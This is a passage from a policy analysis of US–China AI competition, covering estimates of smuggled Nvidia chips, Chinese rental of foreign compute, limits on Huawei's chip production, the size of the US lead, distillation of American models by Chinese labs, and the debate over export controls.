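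An Epoch calculation put the computing power smuggled into China at 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated how many of the chips in known cases reached China, then divided by the share of all smuggling that it assumed those cases represent. It used a share of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Nobody has measured this detection rate for chips, and Epoch chose it partly by comparison with tax evasion, of which authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. The result depends heavily on the rate. If known cases involved 100,000 chips and 80% of them reached China, the total would be 320,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 800,000 at 10%, and 100,000 at 80%.

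In its second calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so Epoch assumed 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and Epoch's range was about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it thought were about 18% of the total. The result was 700,000 chips.

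The two results are fairly close but not fully independent. Five of the cases include both the diversion and the resale of the same chips, and the Financial Times found that Supermicro servers, the subject of the largest diversion case, were popular with Chinese dealers. Epoch averaged the two calculations, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging also narrowed the range, which may make the estimate look more certain than it is.

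Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's 452,000, because Epoch assumes both more chips and better ones. For 2025, Epoch estimated 280,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk 216,000. Epoch also assumed that about half of its chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, so its total for the year was 480,000 H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 312,000. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, while the Institute for Progress puts the share at a fifth. Much of that gap exists because Epoch leaves rented chips out of China's total. If the April count used Epoch's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's, smuggled chips would make up 22% of it.

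Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers sending chips through Malaysia without declaring them would produce such a gap. Recording errors could explain some of it, but probably not a sixfold difference.

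Some investigations have found much smaller amounts. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, followed $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the US restricted the H20. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a state-owned telecoms institute awarding a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. C4ADS counts only chips named in the records, so its totals are a minimum and would exclude large shipments hidden inside servers.

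### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch's list of allegations. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They accuse the employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of these servers to a front company, which passed most of them to China through a network of brokers. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch treats the rest as uncertain and assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

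In a smaller case, the Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. They had falsified shipping records, and investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China. Members of the network also replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China.

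The Megaspeed case depends on an inventory discrepancy. The Singapore cloud company, which the US has since blacklisted, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips were mostly Blackwells, equivalent to 111,000 H100s. They may be in a warehouse or in another country, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. By November 2026, ChinaTalk put the company's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more.

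Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese customers. One was Alibaba, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Before the November rule, companies could generally rent chips to Chinese customers legally but could not ship the same chips to China. Companies that rent and companies that ship both buy large numbers of chips for Southeast Asian data centers and have Chinese customers, so an inspector has to count the machines on site to tell them apart.

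Nvidia's own records are some of the best evidence of what happened to the chips, so its relationship with Megaspeed matters for enforcement. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, whom American officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The board ruled out his return, then reinstated him after 11 days, citing input from senior levels of the US government, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). President Trump later said he had felt strongly that Jensen Huang should come back. On December 1, Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In his prepared remarks, he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy and did not think he had given her confidential information.

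According to ChinaTalk, the reinstatement leaves it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rules. Officials have reason to be cautious because the president has publicly backed the head of a company whose sales the department polices. But the criminal investigation is still open, and the department blacklisted Megaspeed after Huang returned. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. This would help with cases like Megaspeed's if Nvidia shares the data with the government.

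### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad has to get its training data to them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives that held 80 terabytes each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. They carried the data, 4,800 terabytes in all, because sending it over the internet would have taken a long time and might have attracted attention. Their company had rented 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The company planned to train the model there and have it flown back to China.

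Larger companies rent whole sites. According to ChinaTalk, three data centers in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. Two of the Johor data centers belong to DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with "a leading short-form video platform", presumably ByteDance. ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips in Norway.

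Epoch can track only the data centers it knows about. Chinese companies also rent from general cloud providers, which don't reveal how much of their capacity goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates the most they could be renting. It starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier labs have reserved leaves about 9 million. Chinese customers obviously don't rent all of this, but they could be renting well over a million without anyone outside the cloud companies knowing.

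Rented chips are more useful to Chinese labs than their share of the total suggests. Many are Blackwells, and they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provide a third of the labs' compute that could train the most advanced models. Chips in foreign data centers are probably suitable for large training runs despite the distance, because a developer can move its data to them before training starts, as the four engineers did. ChinaTalk had argued in April that the distance made them unsuitable. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwells for six leading models. The labs could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

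The consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centers than other developers do (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). The big internet groups are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, while the startups have smaller reserves.

Southeast Asian governments have mainly tried to stop chips from leaving their countries. Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict its supply of them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The company that sent the four engineers had previously signed its lease with a Malaysian data center through a subsidiary in Singapore. Because Singapore tightened its own controls on AI exports, the data center asked it to register a company in Malaysia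 instead.

Export permits do not restrict Chinese customers who rent chips without moving them. In Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the limits on renting come mostly from the US government. Before the November rule, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

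Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented compute would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The true figure will now probably be lower. Chinese companies could still rent in the United States, because the rule does not cover data centers there, but ChinaTalk expects the government to close that gap. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks middlemen might also lease computing power for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

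### What limits Chinese chip production

Chinese-designed chips are the only source of computing power that the United States cannot cut off by stopping a sale, but foreign suppliers still affect how many China can make. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies on SMIC, a state-backed company in Shanghai, to manufacture their processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data. A shortage of chipmaking equipment limits SMIC's production, and a shortage of memory limits how many finished chips Huawei can assemble.

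Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits make faster, more efficient chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale of these machines to China since 2019. They also restrict sales of some older machines, and Japan has required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. ASML still sells less advanced machines to China and expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. A Chinese company announced a replacement for one of these less advanced machines in 2023 but has never put it to use.

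SMIC makes Huawei's processors with the older machines, at what the industry calls the 7-nanometre level. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes SMIC's failure to advance beyond that level to the equipment controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in September 2026 that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of usable ones.

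Some of the processors in Chinese AI chips come from abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, much of Huawei's 910C production in spring 2026 still depended on processors that TSMC had made before controls tightened. Part of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the April count therefore came from processors designed in China but made in Taiwan, and Huawei cannot replace its stock of them once it runs out.

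The memory shortage is probably worse. South Korean companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. The Chinese memory company CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of that output is usable. CXMT has also begun small-scale production of the next version, HBM3E. If CXMT solves its manufacturing problems, Huawei could assemble more chips even if SMIC doesn't get better equipment.

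All estimates put Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very generous. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls even though Huawei's production rises fivefold, because Nvidia is also making more and better chips. Epoch AI expects less than 4% for 2026. The Institute for Progress estimates 1% to 2%, but it compares Huawei with all American production, which it puts at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s.

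Individual Chinese chips are also weaker than the best American ones. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950. Huawei's older 910C, which joins two processors in one package, has 0.77 times the power of an H100 on paper. But ChinaTalk judged it slightly worse for training than Nvidia's H20, which is counted as 0.15 of an H100. If each 910C were worth no more than an H20, the April total would fall by about 400,000 H100 equivalents. Nobody has published enough independent tests of Huawei's hardware to show which value is more accurate.

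Chinese chips have proved more useful for running models than for training them. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, along with two hours of data from live use, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, which it designed for training, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned.

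### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese companies would buy more American chips if their own government let them. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, according to Hindustan Times. A large number of H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could release them if the shortage became serious. However, officials allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent some imports in 2026, and several reports suggest that officials often ignore smuggled chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

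Regulators have gone further with new data centers that receive state money, telling them to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. These limits give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and a reason to expand. They also leave Chinese developers with less compute in the meantime, which Beijing appears willing to accept.

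American policy now pushes companies in the same direction. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) in 2027 on Nvidia chips and on renting Nvidia computing power. After the remote access rule, it is considering moving up to half of that spending to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Alibaba is shifting money to T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design. None of them has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

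Chinese factories may not be able to fill the orders. SMIC cannot expand quickly, and the rules that BIS tightened in November make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories instead. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Tencent's total investment in 2027 will probably be lower than in 2026, and Alibaba has said it may reduce its long-term target for data centers.

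The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Huawei had about a fifth of the market in 2025, roughly double its 2023 share. These are shares of the chips available to Chinese buyers, so they rise when Nvidia's chips leave the market, even if Chinese factories don't make any more.

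## Why a large chip advantage gives a lead of months

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP reconciled the two figures. IFP compared the top labs in each country and counted the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. It used the past relationship between compute and models' abilities to calculate that a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models.

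The distillation estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, because little other evidence exists. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. That is a large gain, but the small model was learning from its own maker's larger one. A frontier lab learning from a competitor's product is a very different case, so estimating how many months of progress it would gain takes a good deal of guesswork.

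IFP's own figures have also changed. In August, it estimated the American compute advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about 8 months, and said that stopping distillation could add about 7 months more. It took the 7-month figure from an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American AI companies are the ones asking for action against distillation.

### A simple model of the lead

A simple model helps explain why such a large ratio shrinks to a few months. (It is an illustration and not IFP's method.) Suppose that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose also that effective compute grows by the same factor every year in both countries. The lead is then the time Chinese developers need to grow to where American developers are today:

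lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With a ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months (1.083 years), the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor is 2.77 / 1.083 = 2.56, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If distillation halves the lead to 6.5 months, the effective ratio falls to the square root of 16, or 4. Distillation would therefore help Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours also says.

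Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months. IFP thinks that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage to well over 100 times, and that policy could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. In the simple model, a ratio of 100 gives a lead of about 22 months, and a two-year lead requires a ratio of about 170.

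The estimated lead changes a lot with the inputs. IFP says training may be getting at least 10 times more efficient each year, and it expects China's computing power to nearly double in 2027, according to ServerNews. Together these imply that effective compute grows about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of 11 months. IFP's August figures are less consistent. If effective compute grows at least tenfold a year, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of at most 12 months, so distillation could account for no more than 4 of those months, not 7.

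The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's chip data, which cover whole countries, imply a ratio of 7 or 8. At growth of 13 times a year, that ratio gives a lead of nine to ten months, which leaves only about three months to attribute to distillation and everything else.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the relevant measure is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans, not how many chips each country has in total. It judges that China has enough to match the scale of the leading American training runs. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls hurt a whole industry more than they hurt any single run. This probably explains part of why the American lead is only months. But several American tech giants each have a larger number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined,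 so they could concentrate more compute too, and a developer needs chips for much more than the final run.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million covered

DeepSeek's published cost for V3 shows how little the cost of a single training run includes. In its technical report, the company counted 2.788 million H800 hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Those hours equal about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Almost all of the time went into the first stage of training, and post-training took about 5,000 hours, or 0.2%.

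DeepSeek stated that the $6 million figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips rather than renting them, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore comparable to the cost of an American model's final training run, not to a company's budget. 80,000 Hours estimates that such a run cost tens of millions of dollars at the time. DeepSeek's result was impressive even on that comparison, but it was a mistake to conclude that a newcomer could build a frontier model for $6 million.

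### Efficiency, shared research, talent and restricted chips

Part of DeepSeek's saving came from better design. V3 used only a fraction of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K3 does, and it saved memory with multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of the text so far. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese labs with leading the world in this kind of efficiency research. Chip shortages gave them a strong reason to do it. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, adds that Chinese developers accept less precise calculations in exchange for speed and lower cost.

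But an efficiency gain shortens the lag only while American labs lack it. DeepSeek published its methods, so its competitors could copy them. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues that there is little reason to expect labs with few chips to find such improvements faster than labs with many, which can run more experiments. If he is right, home-grown efficiency better explains why Chinese models are cheap than why they are close behind.

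Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists copying other labs' improvements as one of three ways a lab with little compute can keep up, along with inventing better methods and using stronger models' outputs. Chinese researchers read American papers and blog posts, and news of what works also spreads informally. A follower can also save money by waiting, because specialised datasets and practice tasks for training models get cheaper within months. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, and suspects it is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation alone.

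The 13-month estimate may already include some of the benefit of shared research. The simple model assumes that both sides use their compute equally well, but a lab with a sixteenth of the chips can run far fewer experiments and would probably fall behind on efficiency if it couldn't learn from others. Shared research may be why the estimated lead from compute alone isn't longer than 13 months, in which case it can't also explain why the actual lead is shorter.

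Talent has a similar role. Judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. A growing share of those who study in China stay there to work, and China could hardly have several labs near the frontier without them. But many researchers of Chinese origin work for American companies, so the total is weak evidence of which country has the advantage.

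Access to restricted American chips matters a great deal to individual developers. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, through cloud services in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). After the November rule on remote access, Lin cited a person familiar with Moonshot's operations in reporting that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

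Rented chips do not explain why the lead is only months, because IFP's ratio already includes them. They would help explain it only if IFP had missed many of them. If Chinese labs had a third more compute than IFP estimated, the ratio would be 12 instead of 16, and the expected lead would fall by a little over a month.

### How distillation saves computing power

Distillation is an old and mostly uncontroversial technique. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, traces it to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In its original form, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a company selling access to its model does not reveal enough for this. An outsider can only collect the model's answers and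 train another model on them. Developers routinely do the same with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The technique has become more valuable because American companies now use more than half of their compute to train models with reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, but the failed attempts also use compute. A developer that already has a stronger model's solution can skip most of these attempts and train its own model to imitate it.

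Programming suits distillation especially well because anyone can test whether code works, and because American companies can hide much of a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for customers or many of the actions it takes. Coding is where Chinese labs appear to have copied most, according to ChinaTalk. That fits the finding that the lag is shortest in coding, although it would probably be short there anyway, since automatic testing also helps labs train their own models to code through reinforcement learning.

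Chinese labs also distil because good training data is hard to find. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* describes a team that tried Chinese data vendors and found their work too poor to use. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled from Claude "just to be fast".

Zhang Yiming banned ByteDance's Seed team from distilling any models but ByteDance's own. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If distillation is worth half a year of progress, the ban is a serious handicap for a company that Zhang considers years from parity.

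### The accusations and the evidence

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on February 23, 2026. It reported that three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI, a legal research group. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million of those to Alibaba. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and it linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

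The US government has made similar charges. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that DeepSeek had extracted capabilities from American models and trained on restricted Nvidia chips. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Beijing rejected the accusation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible.

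Anthropic and OpenAI can see which accounts send suspicious requests and how many requests they send. Outsiders have to trust the companies' claims about who was behind the accounts, and both companies compete with the labs they accuse. Neither company can see how the answers are used. A Chinese lab might train its best model on them, use them in a failed experiment, or throw most of them away.

The models provide weaker evidence. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation would explain this, but so would ordinary training on web pages, which now contain many chatbot answers. Published weights do not settle the question because they do not come with a list of training data. Academic papers are more direct evidence of intent. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*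 found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that document deliberate efforts to copy the reasoning of leading models, although researchers tied to the military and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of this work.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag since early 2025 as a sign of distillation, since independent invention would be less regular. This argument is poor because, in the simple model, a constant compute ratio produces a constant lag without any copying. The lag has also varied over a longer period, from 4 to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

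It is even harder to tell how much distillation helped. Volume alone does not determine which model is best, since Alibaba distilled the most but China's best model in December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's estimate.

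The White House argued in an April memorandum that distilled models appear to match the originals only on selected benchmarks. If so, distillation shortens the US lead partly by raising test scores rather than ability, which would help explain why Chinese models do worse on private tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was true until recently but is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

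There is good evidence that several Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale. The estimate that this accounts for half of the expected lead is plausible but has a wide margin of error. Either three months or seven would be consistent with what is publicly known.

### Countermeasures

American companies have done most of the work against distillation themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The company says the measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99% and might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards.

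Reducing the data may not reduce the benefit proportionally. One percent of 180 million messages is 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to greatly improve its small model, though matching a frontier model takes far more. Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Chan expects distillation to matter most in post-training, so any slowdown should appear first in updates to existing models. The chip rules have more effect on the large initial training runs for new flagship models.

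According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that coordinate against other competitors risk breaking antitrust law, so IFP wants the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to state that sharing this kind of information is allowed, and Congress to write that protection into law. IFP also wants CAISI to help develop common safeguards, since distillers can turn to whichever company has the weakest.

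Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal and to treat it as seriously as breaches of the chip controls. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify, punish and deter the practice, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). A broad ban could also hurt American developers, who use distillation to make small, cheap models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

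IFP's first recommendation for countering distillation is to tighten the chip controls. A model learns less from imitating a much larger one, so a Chinese lab that cannot train or run large models gains less from each answer it collects.

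## Whether to restrict chip sales or allow them

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell more chips to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wants to limit China's computing power to a tenth of America's. Both want the world's AI to run on American hardware, and Moolenaar accepts that selling chips to Chinese companies can keep them dependent on that hardware. They disagree about how much the chips would help Chinese labs catch up and how much the sales would hold back Huawei.

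### The case for selling

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang argued that the world should build its AI on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and their work makes the chips more useful to other customers. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), notes on his April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that he sees telecoms as a warning. He thinks export controls helped push American companies out of most of the world and left the market to Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. He also told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei's chips, according to a clip in Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026).

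President Trump gave mostly economic reasons when he announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. According to Fortune (2025), he said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. In his post, which TrumpDailyPosts (2025) reproduced, he also accused the Biden administration of making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. In January, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave a reason closer to Huang's, that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

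The economic benefits depended on chip deliveries, and there were very few. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese companies were not keen on the weakened chips in 2024, but they still bought about 1.5 million H20s, so the complaint that the chips were unwanted is only partly right.

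White House officials also had a reason that Trump did not mention. If Huawei could supply Chinese labs anyway, refusing to sell the H200 would cost Nvidia money without slowing the labs. Citing Bloomberg, Moolenaar wrote in a letter of December 12, 2025, that the officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The officials also expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026.

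### Whether China can make do with weaker chips

Huang made a similar point to Patel. He called AI "a parallel computing problem", meaning that developers can split the work among many chips, and asked why China couldn't use its cheap energy to run four or ten times as many weaker ones.

ChinaTalk replied that using more chips loses much of its benefit when the chips are weak. Newer Nvidia chips run 4-bit calculations about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, a gain that is left out when chips are counted in H100-equivalents. Huawei's 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell, so it sits idle longer while a model's weights load. Adding chips increases the delay, because data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Eight linked B200s can read a total of 64 terabytes a second from their own memories but exchange only 14.4 with one another. Huang's claim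 that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines, which cannot train a language model.

Huawei's system shows that stacking works up to a point. Moolenaar concedes that the CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72, but it needs more than five times as many chips. China can probably afford the electricity. Local governments have cut the power bills of some large data centers by up to half, according to Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*. But China has far fewer chips to stack than the White House expected. In April, ChinaTalk put 2026 production of the 910C at 300,000 to 600,000. Even if Huawei also meets its target of 750,000 for the newer Ascend 950PR, the total will be less than 1.4 million.

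### Whether sales slow Chinese self-reliance

Huang also argues that export controls may have sped up China's chip industry, according to *Jensen Huang*, a summary of his interview with Patel. In October 2025, he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025).

China's government wanted self-reliance long before the controls. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and other industries on which the United States had never placed comparable restrictions. China's national AI plan also dates from 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. But the controls did change later policy. In *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, the German research institute MERICS attributes China's later efforts to pool scarce computing power partly to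 the controls.

Sales do not seem to have slowed China's push to develop its own chips. Huawei roughly doubled its market share between 2023 and 2025, although Nvidia was selling H20s for much of that time. The government also launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, according to Jordamøn. But Chinese buyers knew that Washington might cut them off, as it did in April 2025, so this period doesn't show what they would have done if they could have counted on continued sales.

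The H200 was a better test because Washington was now offering a chip several times as powerful as the H20. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. In some cases, officials reportedly required buyers to purchase Chinese chips too. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

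*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that China would use imported H200s as a stopgap while its own factories expanded. That is a serious problem for Huang's argument, because Nvidia can't make Chinese companies dependent on its chips if their government limits how many they buy.

Huang's argument about software is stronger. The consultant Paul Triolo told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Chinese developers still say they prefer Nvidia's chips, and they have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's while they can get Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 and failed, according to the Financial Times. It is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.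 If V5 succeeds, China will be close to the outcome Huang called horrible.

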